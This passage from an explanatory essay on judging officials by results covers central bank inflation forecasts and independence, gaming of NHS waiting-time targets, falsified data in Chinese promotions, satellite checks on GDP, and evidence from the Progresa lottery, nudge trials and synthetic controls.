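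The Fed's forecasts cover calendar years, so they don't fit in the table, but they were just as inaccurate. In December 2020 the median Fed policymaker expected inflation of 1.9% in 2022, according to the AIER, a free-market think tank. A year later the forecast was still only 2.6%. Prices rose by 5.4% in the year to November 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) gave an error margin of plus or minus 1 point for 2022, meant to contain the result about 70% of the time. The 2020 forecast missed by 3.5 times that margin. If errors followed a bell curve, a miss this large would happen in fewer than one in 2,000 forecasts. But the margin was based on errors made between 2000 and 2019, when inflation was mostly calm, so it was a poor guide to how large errors could be.

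Fed policymakers were also slow to learn from their mistakes. The AIER reports that they raised their inflation projection every quarter from June 2020 to December 2022. If upward and downward revisions had been equally likely, the chance of ten upward revisions in a row would have been about one in 1,000. New shocks kept arriving, which explains some of this. But the San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) found the same pattern before the pandemic, when inflation was mostly below 2% and policymakers kept lowering their forecasts. In both periods, the forecasts started near 2%, and past revisions helped predict the next error.

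The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares a decade of its forecasts with simple alternatives. One year ahead, a formula that used only past inflation had errors about 20% larger than the Bank's. Two and three years ahead, the formula did as well as the Bank. The experts in Tetlock's study also had trouble beating simple extrapolation. The Bank's longer forecasts matter because interest rates can take a year or more to have their full effect on inflation.

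### Bernanke's review and what changed

Bernanke found little reason to criticize the Bank of England more than its peers, but he found serious problems with its methods. Some software was so out of date that staff had to move results between models by hand. Staff also tended to make small adjustments to the previous forecast, which could hide changes in the economy.

The Bank's forecasts are also harder to score because, by convention, the Bank assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected and that the government would do only what it had already announced. In February 2021 the Bank therefore assumed that the government would end its scheme to pay furloughed workers on schedule, although most people expected an extension. The government extended it soon afterwards, and unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast. These assumptions didn't always match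 what the policymakers believed, as Bernanke points out, so a forecast could score badly because of the convention.

He recommended putting less weight on the central forecast and publishing alternative scenarios alongside it. The Bank has since adopted much of this advice. Its central forecast used to represent the committee's best collective judgement, but is now a baseline that a majority considers reasonable. Staff have improved how their main model handles energy, and they publish the code they use to evaluate forecasts. In April 2026, while a war in Iran was disrupting energy supplies, the Bank published no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, discusses the change in *Central reservations*.

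Scenarios may be more useful than a single number, but they are harder to prove wrong. In the mildest of the Bank's three April scenarios, described by Reuters (2026), oil and gas prices followed the path markets expected, and inflation peaked a little above 3.5% at the end of 2026. Energy prices then rose further, and by November the Bank expected inflation of about 5% by mid-2027. Nobody can count the April scenario as a failed forecast, because energy prices did not follow the path it assumed. One remedy would be for the committee to publish its preferred path of interest rates, which would at least show its plans. Aikman and Barwell (2026) list this among the ideas that people who follow the Bank thought the review had left open.

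### Whether policymakers improve on their staff

Fed policymakers see a forecast by the Fed's own economists before making their own. In 2008 the economists Christina and David Romer tested whether the policymakers added anything by finding the mix of the two forecasts that would have best predicted what happened. If policymakers knew something their staff didn't, the best mix should have given some weight to both.

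For inflation and unemployment, the most accurate combination of the staff's and policymakers' forecasts gave almost all the weight to the staff's. If the staff expected 3% inflation and the policymakers expected 2%, the best prediction was about 3%. The Romers also found signs that policymakers acted on the differences between the forecasts when they set interest rates, so the policymakers' worse forecasts probably affected policy.

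The policymakers' forecasts reflected their own views of what the Fed ought to do, so they weren't quite comparable with the staff's. The evidence was also limited, and Christina Romer called the study a first pass at the topic in an interview with the Minneapolis Fed. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers did improve on staff forecasts in more recent years, especially when the economy was weak or uncertain. Judgement may help most when models are least reliable. But neither study shows whether policymakers are good at setting interest rates, which is what they were appointed to do.

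### Friedman's thermostat

Judging interest-rate decisions by how inflation changed afterward can be misleading. The economist Milton Friedman explained why by comparing a central bank to a thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature stays the same. Someone who compared fuel use with indoor temperature would find no relationship, and might conclude that the furnace does nothing.

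Suppose inflation is 2% when the interest rate is 4% and there are no shocks, and each extra percentage point on the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point. Three central banks face the same five shocks. The passive bank never changes its rate, the cautious bank offsets half of each shock, and the perfect bank offsets all of it. Each cell shows the interest rate, then inflation.

| Shock to inflation | Passive bank | Cautious bank | Perfect bank |
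|---|---|---|---|
| +2 points | 4%, 4% | 6%, 3% | 8%, 2% |
| +1 point | 4%, 3% | 5%, 2.5% | 6%, 2% |
| None | 4%, 2% | 4%, 2% | 4%, 2% |
| −1 point | 4%, 1% | 3%, 1.5% | 2%, 2% |
| −2 points | 4%, 0% | 2%, 1% | 0%, 2% |

In every row, raising the interest rate lowers inflation by the same amount, but neither bank's data show this. The perfect bank moves its rate between 0% and 8% while inflation stays at 2%, so its data show no relationship between the rate and inflation. The cautious bank's data are even more misleading because inflation is always higher when its rate is higher, which makes it look as if raising rates causes inflation.

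No real central bank can foresee every shock, but if it responds correctly to everything it knows, only surprises push inflation off target. Those surprises are unrelated to the interest rate the bank chose, so the correlation between the rate and inflation is still about zero.

The thermostat problem also affects forecast scores. When a central bank controls inflation well, anyone can forecast accurately by always saying 2%, so the Bank of England might forecast no better than a simple formula even if its economists were excellent. But this doesn't excuse the Bank's record from 2022 to 2025, when its two-year forecasts had a typical error of 4.9 percentage points. It is also hard to tell whether inflation stayed near 2% in the earlier, calmer years because central banks were skilled or because the shocks were small.

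### Supply shocks or late action

People who blame supply shocks for the inflation of 2021 to 2023 point to shortages after the pandemic and to the rise in energy and food prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. The Bank's staff reran the forecast with the later energy prices and found that energy accounted for about half of the miss. Other global factors explained most of the rest. The ECB's December 2021 projections were 8 points too low by the end of 2022. *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model* (Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic, 2025) attributes about 70% of the inflation error to energy and food.

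These are the central banks' own explanations, based on their own models, and they resemble the bad-luck defence that Tetlock's experts used. They may still be right, but they leave a lot unexplained. If energy and food account for 70% of an 8-point error, the remaining 2.4 points are more than three times the ECB's typical error before the pandemic. In Britain, inflation also lasted longer than the shocks could explain, and the Bank of England's forecasts of wages and prices kept turning out too low. "Global factors" may also include policy mistakes. If every central bank keeps interest rates too low, demand rises everywhere and pushes up the price of traded goods, and each bank sees part of that increase as an outside shock.

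Critics say central banks should have acted sooner. AIER's *Rethinking the Fed's Framework* (2025) argues that supply problems can't explain how high inflation rose or how long it lasted, and that the Fed kept treating it as temporary through 2021 despite growing evidence that it wasn't. Eggertsson and Kohn, in *The inflation surge of the 2020s*, partly blame the Fed's new strategy and its guidance about future interest rates. The Fed adopted the strategy, which put more emphasis on employment, in August 2020 in response to years of inflation below 2%.

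The critics disagree about which part of the strategy did the damage. AIER blames the decision to aim for 2% inflation on average, which allowed inflation to run above 2% for a while after being below it. In *Did the Federal Reserve’s 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation*, Romer and Romer (2024) read the Fed's policy documents and found that this change made little difference. They think the Fed's weaker commitment to acting before inflation appeared mattered more, and its greater emphasis on employment mattered most.

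Part of this dispute is about goals. Raising interest rates can't produce more gas, and the shock may have passed before the higher rates take effect. A central bank can therefore have good reason to accept high inflation for a while rather than put people out of work. Someone who cares more about inflation than unemployment will want it to act sooner, even if they agree about what caused prices to rise.

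Comparing central banks across countries is useful because they faced some of the same shocks but responded at different times. With the substantial benefit of hindsight, Bernanke concluded that all seven central banks he studied were slow to respond. The table lists them by the date of their first interest rate increase.

| | First increase | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2021 | 7.5% |
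| New Zealand | October 2021 | 7.3% |
| United Kingdom | December 2021 | 11.1% |
| Canada | March 2022 | 8.1% |
| United States | March 2022 | 9.1% |
| Sweden | April 2022 | 10.2% |
| Euro area | July 2022 | 10.6% |

Apart from Britain, countries that raised rates later generally had higher inflation peaks. This is only weak support for the critics, because with seven cases, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in six. Energy is also a confounder, since Norway and Canada export oil and gas, and New Zealand didn't depend on Russian gas, while the euro area did. Most of the peaks also came in the second half of 2022, too soon for a difference of a few months in raising rates to have changed inflation by 3 points.

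Timing also doesn't seem to have been decisive in two countries outside this group. Brazil started raising rates in March 2021, a year before the Fed, and its inflation still reached 12%. Japan didn't raise rates until 2024, and its inflation peaked at 4.3%. Both cases have the thermostat problem. Brazil raised rates early partly because its inflation was already rising, and Japan could wait because its inflation had been near zero for decades. Together, the comparisons suggest that faster action would have reduced inflation somewhat but couldn't have prevented the surge.

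Some economists foresaw the surge in inflation, at least in the United States. In February 2021 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, warned that the government's $1.9 trillion stimulus could cause inflation of a kind not seen in a generation. But in June 2022 he said that bringing inflation down would take about five years of unemployment above 5%, and it fell most of the way back while unemployment stayed around 4%. A president who trusted this later forecast because Summers had been right in 2021 would have been badly misled.

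### Independence and low inflation

A politician facing an election may want low interest rates now, even if they cause inflation later. Many countries have therefore given control of interest rates to officials whom the government can't easily dismiss. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3%. New Zealand and Spain had some of the least independent central banks and average inflation of about 8%. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, so it seemed that countries could have lower inflation without losing growth or jobs.

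Later research covers more countries and is less clear-cut. In 2010 Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies of central bank independence. They found that journals had favoured results showing a benefit, but that some benefit remained after they corrected for this. In 2020 Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation across 118 developing countries.

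But countries don't adopt central bank independence at random. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and voters who hate inflation may both demand an independent central bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that powerful banks and other financial firms, which lose money when prices rise, also push for both independence and low inflation. When he took account of their influence, independence no longer predicted inflation. If he is right, a country that copied Germany's central bank law without having similar political opposition to inflation would do little to keep prices stable.

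A sudden change in the law makes a better test. In May 1997 a new British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, and bond prices soon showed that investors expected lower inflation. British voters' dislike of inflation can't have grown much in a few days, so the law itself probably changed expectations. But bond prices reflect expected rather than actual inflation, which had already fallen a long way in Britain by then.

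Turkey shows what can happen when a central bank loses its independence in practice. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021 and insisted that high interest rates cause inflation, a conclusion the cautious bank's data seem to support. From September 2021 to November 2022 the central bank cut its rate from 19% to 9%, and inflation rose from about 20% to about 85%. Turkey's neighbours faced the same rise in energy prices but had nowhere near as much inflation. Because the case is extreme, it is better evidence that a government can do great damage by controlling interest rates than that a little more independence helps a country like Sweden.

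This partly supports Gibbons's proposal to extend experts' power. Independent central banks have probably kept inflation lower than politicians would have, though by less than the comparison of 16 countries suggests. How well they forecast is a separate question, and independence didn't help them forecast in 2021.

### Inflation and political pressure in 2026

Inflation is again above target in both Britain and the United States, and energy prices are again a large part of the reason. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November puts UK inflation at 3.5% in September. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee raised its interest rate to 4% that month, although it saw little sign so far that higher energy prices were pushing up wages and other prices. It acted partly because years of high inflation may have made firms quicker to raise prices and workers quicker to seek higher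 pay. This looks like an attempt to avoid acting late again, but the thermostat problem will make it hard to judge, because if inflation falls quickly, critics could say the increase was unnecessary.

US inflation reached 4.2% in May 2026, a three-year high. That month Kevin Warsh replaced Powell as chair of the Fed. President Trump, who wants lower interest rates, had chosen Warsh after Warsh publicly called for them. But by July Warsh was promising to bring inflation down and keep the Fed independent, according to Rugaber's *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026). *Fact-checking Trump's claims that there 'is no real inflation'* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Trump called for a rate cut again on 6 December, days before a meeting at which the Fed was widely expected to raise rates.

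The episode also shows a weakness in studies of independence, which mostly score countries by their laws. A president can pressure a central bank through appointments and threats of dismissal, and officials can resist, without any change in the law. In December 2025 the Fed's board unanimously reappointed the heads of its regional banks, who take turns voting on interest rates. Ma (2025), in *The Fed just ‘Trump-proofed’ itself with a unanimous move*, presents this as a way to pre-empt a leadership shake-up. None of these events would change the Fed's score on a legal index.

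Warsh's record will be harder to score than Powell's. When the Fed's 19 policymakers were due to submit forecasts in June 2026, Warsh didn't provide one, because he opposes giving guidance about future policy. As a result, outsiders can check the forecasts of the other 18 policymakers but not the chair's. His objection has some merit, since Eggertsson and Kohn blame earlier guidance for part of the inflation.

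## Performance targets for hospitals and local officials

Many officials report the results they are judged by, unlike central banks, which don't compile the inflation figures used to judge them. Even officials who can't alter their figures can change how they work to make the figures look better.

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, where contractors taught children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on each child's gain in test scores, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test. As a result, the scores no longer measured what the children knew, and the children had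 spent lesson time on test answers instead of the material they needed to learn.

People often confuse this with Goodhart's law, which concerns prediction. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The British government ran into this problem in the 1980s, when it tried and failed to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. A pattern can break down even if every figure is accurate. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on old death records would have picked him out in 1988. But if Shipman had known how many deaths would trigger an alarm, he would probably have stayed below that number, and an accurate,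 normal death count would no longer have been good evidence that a doctor was safe.

### Hospital waiting times in England

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had struggled with long waits for 40 years when the government began rating NHS organisations in England in 2001. Each trust, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances, received between zero and three stars a year. The rating used about 50 measures, but a few key targets counted most. The government published the results to shame poorly performing trusts, whose managers risked losing their jobs, while trusts that did well could earn more freedom from inspection. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" and report that it lasted until the fifth set of ratings in July 2005.

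Reported waits fell quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By spring 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were using them. Since 1996, ambulance trusts had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After this became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. The penalties therefore seem to have mattered more than the target itself.

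Waits might have fallen anyway, so the rest of the United Kingdom makes a useful comparison. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but didn't publish star ratings or punish managers for missing targets. In March 2003, almost none of the patients waiting for a planned hospital admission in England had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a case study of Bevan's research written for the official scoring of British universities, stresses that such natural experiments are rare in public policy.

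### How hospitals gamed the targets

Bevan and Hood also found a lot of gaming. The most harmful kind was shifting effort to what the targets covered at the expense of everything else. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. A target for follow-ups would have prevented this, but no list of targets covers everything a hospital does, and the star ratings bore no relation to the quality of hospitals' intensive care. Bevan and Hood propose keeping managers unsure what inspectors will check and when, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on. They also want inspectors to visit in person, because staff often tell visitors about problems that don't show up in the data.

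When the pass mark is a four-hour limit, a hospital gains nothing by treating someone after three hours instead of three hours and fifty minutes, or by hurrying to treat a patient who has already waited five. One study found that the number of patients leaving emergency departments peaked at the four-hour mark. Some ambulance trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, which helped them meet their 75% target but left rural patients waiting longer. Scoring the average wait would reward every minute saved, but it could hide a few very long waits, so publishing the whole distribution would help. Raising the pass mark for hospitals that beat it would be a mistake, because when Soviet planners did this to factories, managers learned to exceed the plan only slightly.

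Officials can also improve a score by choosing easier cases. There are anecdotal reports of surgeons avoiding high-risk patients after death rates became public, although these patients often have the most to gain from surgery. A surgeon's death rate depends partly on luck, which gives surgeons a reason to be cautious. If 2% of patients die on average, a surgeon who operates on 100 people a year expects two deaths, but has about a one in seven chance of four or more through bad luck alone. Adjusting for how ill the patients were helps, but Bevan and Hood doubt that it can solve the problem when deaths are so rare. Pooling several years of results would reduce the effect of luck, and someone other than the surgeon could decide who gets an operation. Ambulance trusts similarly decided which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

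Finally, some trusts reported false figures. In a third of trusts, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" ambulance response times to bring them under eight minutes. This can leave a spike just before the limit, whereas the number of responses normally declines fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. In some cases junior staff were following bad procedures, but in others the changes looked deliberate. Five of the nine cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

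Independent audits guard against false data, but England had them only occasionally. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three and reporting errors at 19. Bevan and Hood note that a cynic might think ministers preferred not to check, because good figures made them look good too. Auditors therefore need to be independent of the government as well as of the hospitals.

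### Whether the gains were real

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. Defenders of the targets are more confident. In an account of the research by LSE, Bevan's university, the journalist Nicholas Timmins says he has no doubt that the approach worked. In 2010 the economist Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland and found that the targets had cut waiting times without reducing less closely monitored care or worsening patients' health at discharge.

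Patients' own reports also partly support the defenders. In a 2002–03 survey, 69% said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, and two years later 77% did. Since hospitals didn't write these answers, the rise is good evidence that waits got shorter. But the official figure for the later year was 96%. Some patients may have misjudged how long they waited, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

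On balance, the targets probably did what ministers most wanted. A patient who got a new hip six months sooner benefited even if another hospital had manipulated its waiting list. But a score that makes people work harder can still be a poor measure of who is best. A three-star hospital could have a scandalously poor clinical service, so a minister who promoted managers by their hospitals' star ratings might well have promoted the wrong ones.

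### Promotion by results in China

According to a popular account of China's economic boom, the strength of its system was choosing the right people: local officials competed for promotion, and those whose areas grew fastest won. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) studied the top leaders of China's provinces between 1979 and 1995. Leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

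Later work has challenged this. *Meritocracy or Patronage*, which covers provincial officials from 1978 to 2020, finds that economic performance didn't improve their chances of promotion, but having worked with central leaders did. Growth may have counted for more in the early years, which would partly reconcile the two results. The economist Michael Wiebe found no correlation between growth and promotion in the prefectures, one level below the provinces. Wiebe then repeated the main studies that had found one, and *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021) reports that their results came from data errors or disappeared after reasonable changes to the analysis. Wiebe suggests that local governments may have pursued growth for the tax revenue instead, after a 1994 reform shifted much of their income to Beijing.

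Even if the link between growth and promotion is real, it doesn't show that the system found good leaders. Growth over a few years is mostly noise, as Easterly and Pennings showed for heads of government, and local officials had a reason to exaggerate it. Average reported growth between 1999 and 2016 was 9.3% a year in the national figures, 11.1% in the provinces' figures and 11.7% in the prefectures'. These averages give bigger economies more weight, so they should roughly agree, but lower levels of government seem to have exaggerated more.

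The clearest evidence of how exaggeration affects promotions comes from China's One Child Policy. Provincial governments judged mayors partly on how well they enforced it, using population figures that the mayors reported themselves. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016) found that reporting population growth lower by one person per 1,000 raised a mayor's chance of promotion by 13%, about as much as a 10% larger economy did. They then used census data to work out the real figures for each city, and found that mayors who had actually kept births down were no more likely to be promoted than those who hadn't.

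According to Suárez Serrato and colleagues, the provinces were trying to reward performance but underestimated how much mayors would lie, so they ended up promoting mayors more or less at random. Mayors misreported less in years when audits were stronger. Perfect audits would have let the provinces pick the mayors who were best at restricting births, but many people would hold that record against a candidate for higher office.

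### Checking growth against night-time lights

If a national government exaggerates, nobody above it can send in auditors. Satellites offer a partial substitute, because places tend to get brighter at night as they get richer, and governments can't easily fake the images. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared the growth that countries reported with how much brighter they became at night. The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary.

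The method works if a given amount of growth produces a similar increase in light in democracies and autocracies, even if the exact increase is unknown. Suppose that when lights increase by 10%, democracies typically report 3% growth. If autocracies report 4% for the same increase, the extra percentage point is probably exaggeration. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% becomes 2.7%. Over 20 years, an economy that really grew by 49% would appear to have grown by 70%.

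The main objection is that lights may not respond to growth in autocracies as they do elsewhere. Bluhm and McCord found that the response depends on local conditions even in the United States and Germany, where official figures are reliable. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) finds that it varies between countries and with the size of the areas compared, and warns against applying one conversion mechanically to poor, agricultural or dimly lit places. If autocracies grow in ways that produce less light, their official figures would look inflated even if they were accurate.

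Martinez adjusted for many differences between countries, including how rich they were and what they produced, and the gap remained. It was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez adds that the excess growth is concentrated in public investment and government spending, which outsiders can't verify. Little of it is in international trade, where the other country keeps records too. Differences in street lighting wouldn't easily produce this pattern. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate is therefore strong, but the 35% is a rough average, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular government is lying.

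This affects the studies of leaders and growth, which relied on official figures. If growth figures in autocracies are all 35% too high, Easterly and Pennings's estimate of the leader effect in autocracies falls from 1.35 percentage points a year to 1.0, about the same as in democracies. The calculation is crude, but it is another reason to doubt that autocrats affect growth more than democratic leaders do.

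Martinez told VOA (2022) that democracies have journalists, opposition legislators and freedom of information requests to keep their official figures accurate. Some outside scrutiny is possible in autocracies too. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares Chinese cities' rankings by reported GDP with their rankings by night-time light. Cities exaggerated less where social media posts about the local economy included specific figures, while posts without figures made no such difference. Cities with more honest governments may also publish more figures, so the evidence is only suggestive.

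### Dismissing the head of a statistics agency

A ruler who doesn't produce the figures may still have power over the people who do. After the Soviet census of 1937 gave unwelcome results, Stalin's government executed the officials in charge of it. In a far milder American case, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in August 2025. The bureau, which measures employment and inflation, had reported weak job growth for July and sharply reduced its estimates for the previous two months. Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the report. He offered no evidence, as Mutikani (2026) notes in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. The bureau routinely revises early estimates as more employers answer its survey, so a large revision shows that the first estimate was poor, but not that anyone rigged it.

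Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy ran the bureau until 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had worked there since 2015. That same day the bureau published its largest downward revisions since the ones McEntarfer lost her job over. It had also reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation. Mutikani found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data.

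The dismissal could still make the figures less useful. If a commissioner may be fired after a weak report, voters have less reason to believe a strong one, even when it is accurate. Campbell had thought the bureau's cost-of-living index was relatively immune to distortion, and suggested studying how such measures stay that way. Career staff seem to be part of the reason. Matsumoto, the bureau's only political appointee, told senators that career staff would have to approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance.

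The bureau now has fewer of those staff. Estimates suggested that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after mass layoffs and resignations across the government. The bureau has also shrunk the sample of prices behind its inflation figures because it lacks resources. It has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap in its history, because a government shutdown stopped the survey. These problems make the numbers noisier and errors harder to catch, even if nobody falsifies anything.

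The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, mostly career staff who work on policy. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, welcomed Matsumoto's nomination but fears that the change will include statisticians, who would then be easier to replace with loyalists.

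## Randomized trials and comparison countries

Even honest figures don't show what would have happened without a government's policies. For some policies, researchers can estimate this well, either because a lottery decided which places got the policy first or because enough similar countries didn't adopt it.

### Progresa's lottery

In 1997 Mexico's government started Progresa, which paid poor rural families 90 pesos a month if they went to clinic check-ups, and more for each child who attended school. The school grants were larger for older children, and for girls at the ages when girls tended to drop out.

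Mexico's government couldn't afford to start PROGRESA everywhere at once. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of PROGRESA on Health in Mexico*, it chose 506 of the 50,000 eligible communities for a trial. It picked 320 of them by lottery to get the programme in 1998, and the rest had to wait for up to two years. Most eligible villages would have had to wait anyway, so the trial did little harm to the villages that lost the lottery.

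If villages had applied to join, the first ones might have had the keenest mayors or the best teachers, and their children might have done better even without the money. After a lottery, the two groups differ only by chance, and those differences shrink as the number of villages grows. Suppose school enrolment varies between villages with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The difference between two villages picked at random then has a standard deviation of 21 points. The difference between the averages of 320 villages and 186 villages has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, so chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap of 5 points.

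Interviewers visited about 24,000 households several times between November 1997 and November 1999. Enrolment rose, especially among girls at secondary school, and the results implied that children would get about 0.7 extra years of schooling. Young children in the programme villages were ill less often, grew about a centimetre taller and were less likely to be anaemic.

Mexican presidents usually scrapped their predecessors' anti-poverty programmes, so the officials who designed Progresa hoped that good evidence would help it outlive the government that created it. An outside body, the International Food Policy Research Institute, evaluated the programme, according to the Center for Global Development. In 2000 the ruling party lost the presidency for the first time in 71 years. The new president, Vicente Fox, kept Progresa, extended it to the cities and renamed it.

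The trial probably helped, but we can't tell how much from one programme that survived one change of government. Politicians had another reason to like Progresa, according to slides published by SARPN, a southern African network on poverty. Families receive the cash before the next election, although the benefits of healthier children come after it. The evidence didn't protect the programme permanently, and President Andrés Manuel López Obrador replaced it in 2019, when the trial was two decades old.

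### Why published trials look too good

Governments have since tested many smaller policies, including "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or the prices. For example, a city might reword a letter about unpaid bills. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares all 126 randomized trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States with trials of nudges published in academic journals. Nudge units are teams that design and test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people.

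In trials published in journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points, an increase of 33.4%. In the nudge units' complete records, the average increase was 1.4 points, or 8.0%. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the difference comes from selective publication, made worse by small samples. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest.

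Small samples make selective publication worse because a small trial can reach statistical significance only by overestimating a modest effect. Suppose every nudge has a true effect of 1.4 points, and a small trial's estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The estimate must then be at least 5.9 points to be significant. About 7% of trials will reach that threshold by luck, and their average estimate will be 7.2 points, five times the true effect. With larger trials, whose standard error is 0.5 points, about 80% will find a significant benefit, and the average estimate among those will be only 1.6 points.

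A politician's record can be distorted in the same way without anyone lying. A minister who runs 20 pilots of useless policies has about a 40% chance of getting at least one significant success, and is likely to mention that one in a speech. A fair record must include every trial, so somebody has to list the trials before the results are known. The nudge units' full record is less impressive than the results published in journals, but it is still good because a letter that persuades 1.4 more people in every 100 costs almost nothing to send.

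### Building a second Venezuela

Researchers can't randomly assign presidents to countries, but they can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of similar places used to estimate what would have happened without a policy or ruler. Hugo Chávez, who governed Venezuela from 1999 until his death in 2013, is a good example because his record looks so different when compared with a synthetic control. He nationalized much of the economy while oil prices rose sharply. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the economist Joseph Stiglitz called Venezuela's growth "very impressive" in 2007.

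Absher, Grier and Grier (2018), in *The Economic & Social Consequences of Left-Populist Regimes in Latin America*, estimated what Chávez's rule did to incomes in four steps:

1. Choose "donor" countries that resemble Venezuela but had no such change of regime. They used 24, all either in the Americas or important energy exporters.
2. Find the weights, adding up to 100%, that make the mix match Venezuela as closely as possible before 1999, both in income and in things that predict income, such as education.
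3. Keep the weights fixed and follow the mix after 1999. The gap between Venezuela and the mix is the estimated effect.
4. Repeat the exercise for each donor, as if it had been the one to change regime. If many donors show gaps as large as Venezuela's, the gap may be chance.

Suppose a country's income is $10,000 a person, and its two donors have incomes of $6,000 and $16,000. A mix of 60% of the first donor and 40% of the second also has an income of $10,000. If the donors later reach $8,000 and $20,000, the mix reaches $12,800. If the country has reached only $11,000 by then, it has grown by 10% but is 14% poorer than its control.

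Synthetic Venezuela, the mix of countries used for comparison, was 44% Nigeria, 21% Norway, 17% El Salvador, 15% Peru and 2% Saudi Arabia. The real Venezuela was about 30% poorer than this mix by the end of the data, which stop before the worst of the collapse under Chávez's successor.

This mix deserves some suspicion because it averages incomes in dollars, so rich countries matter more than their weights suggest. If Norway's income is around $50,000 a person, Norway alone contributes $10,500 to the average, probably more than the other four countries together. The result therefore depends heavily on whether Venezuela under another president would have used the oil boom as well as Norway did. The mix also matched Venezuela's income before 1999 only roughly, with a typical error of $937 a person, compared with $100 for the control that Absher and colleagues built for Bolivia.

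An earlier study, Grier and Maynard's *The economic consequences of Hugo Chavez* (2016), makes the finding more believable. They used older data and got a closer match from a mix of countries that included Canada and Iran instead of Norway and Nigeria, and they too found Venezuela almost a third poorer than its control. Poverty, health and inequality all improved under Chávez, but they also improved in the control countries, so Grier and Maynard don't credit him with the gains. Absher and colleagues are slightly more favorable, because they found that infant mortality was a little lower than in the control for most of the 2000s.

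It is less clear how much of the lost income to blame on Chávez himself. The Independent Institute reports that the gap in Grier and Maynard's study had passed $3,500 a person after five years. By then his opponents had briefly overthrown him in a coup and shut down the oil industry with a strike. Kronick and Rodríguez (2023) argue that battles among elites led to the most destructive policy choices in all three of Venezuela's great economic collapses since independence. A synthetic control measures the combined effect of everything that changed from 1999 on, so it can't separate Chávez's effect from that of the people trying to remove him.

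Free-market economists have often used this method against left-wing governments, but its results don't always support their views. Escalante applied it to Chile under Augusto Pinochet, the dictator known for his market reforms, and found that income per person was well below the control's for at least 15 years after the coup.

### Fifty-one populists

Chance can greatly affect the result in a single case, as with the deaths of leaders in office. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023), in *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, therefore built a separate control for each of many populist governments and averaged the results.

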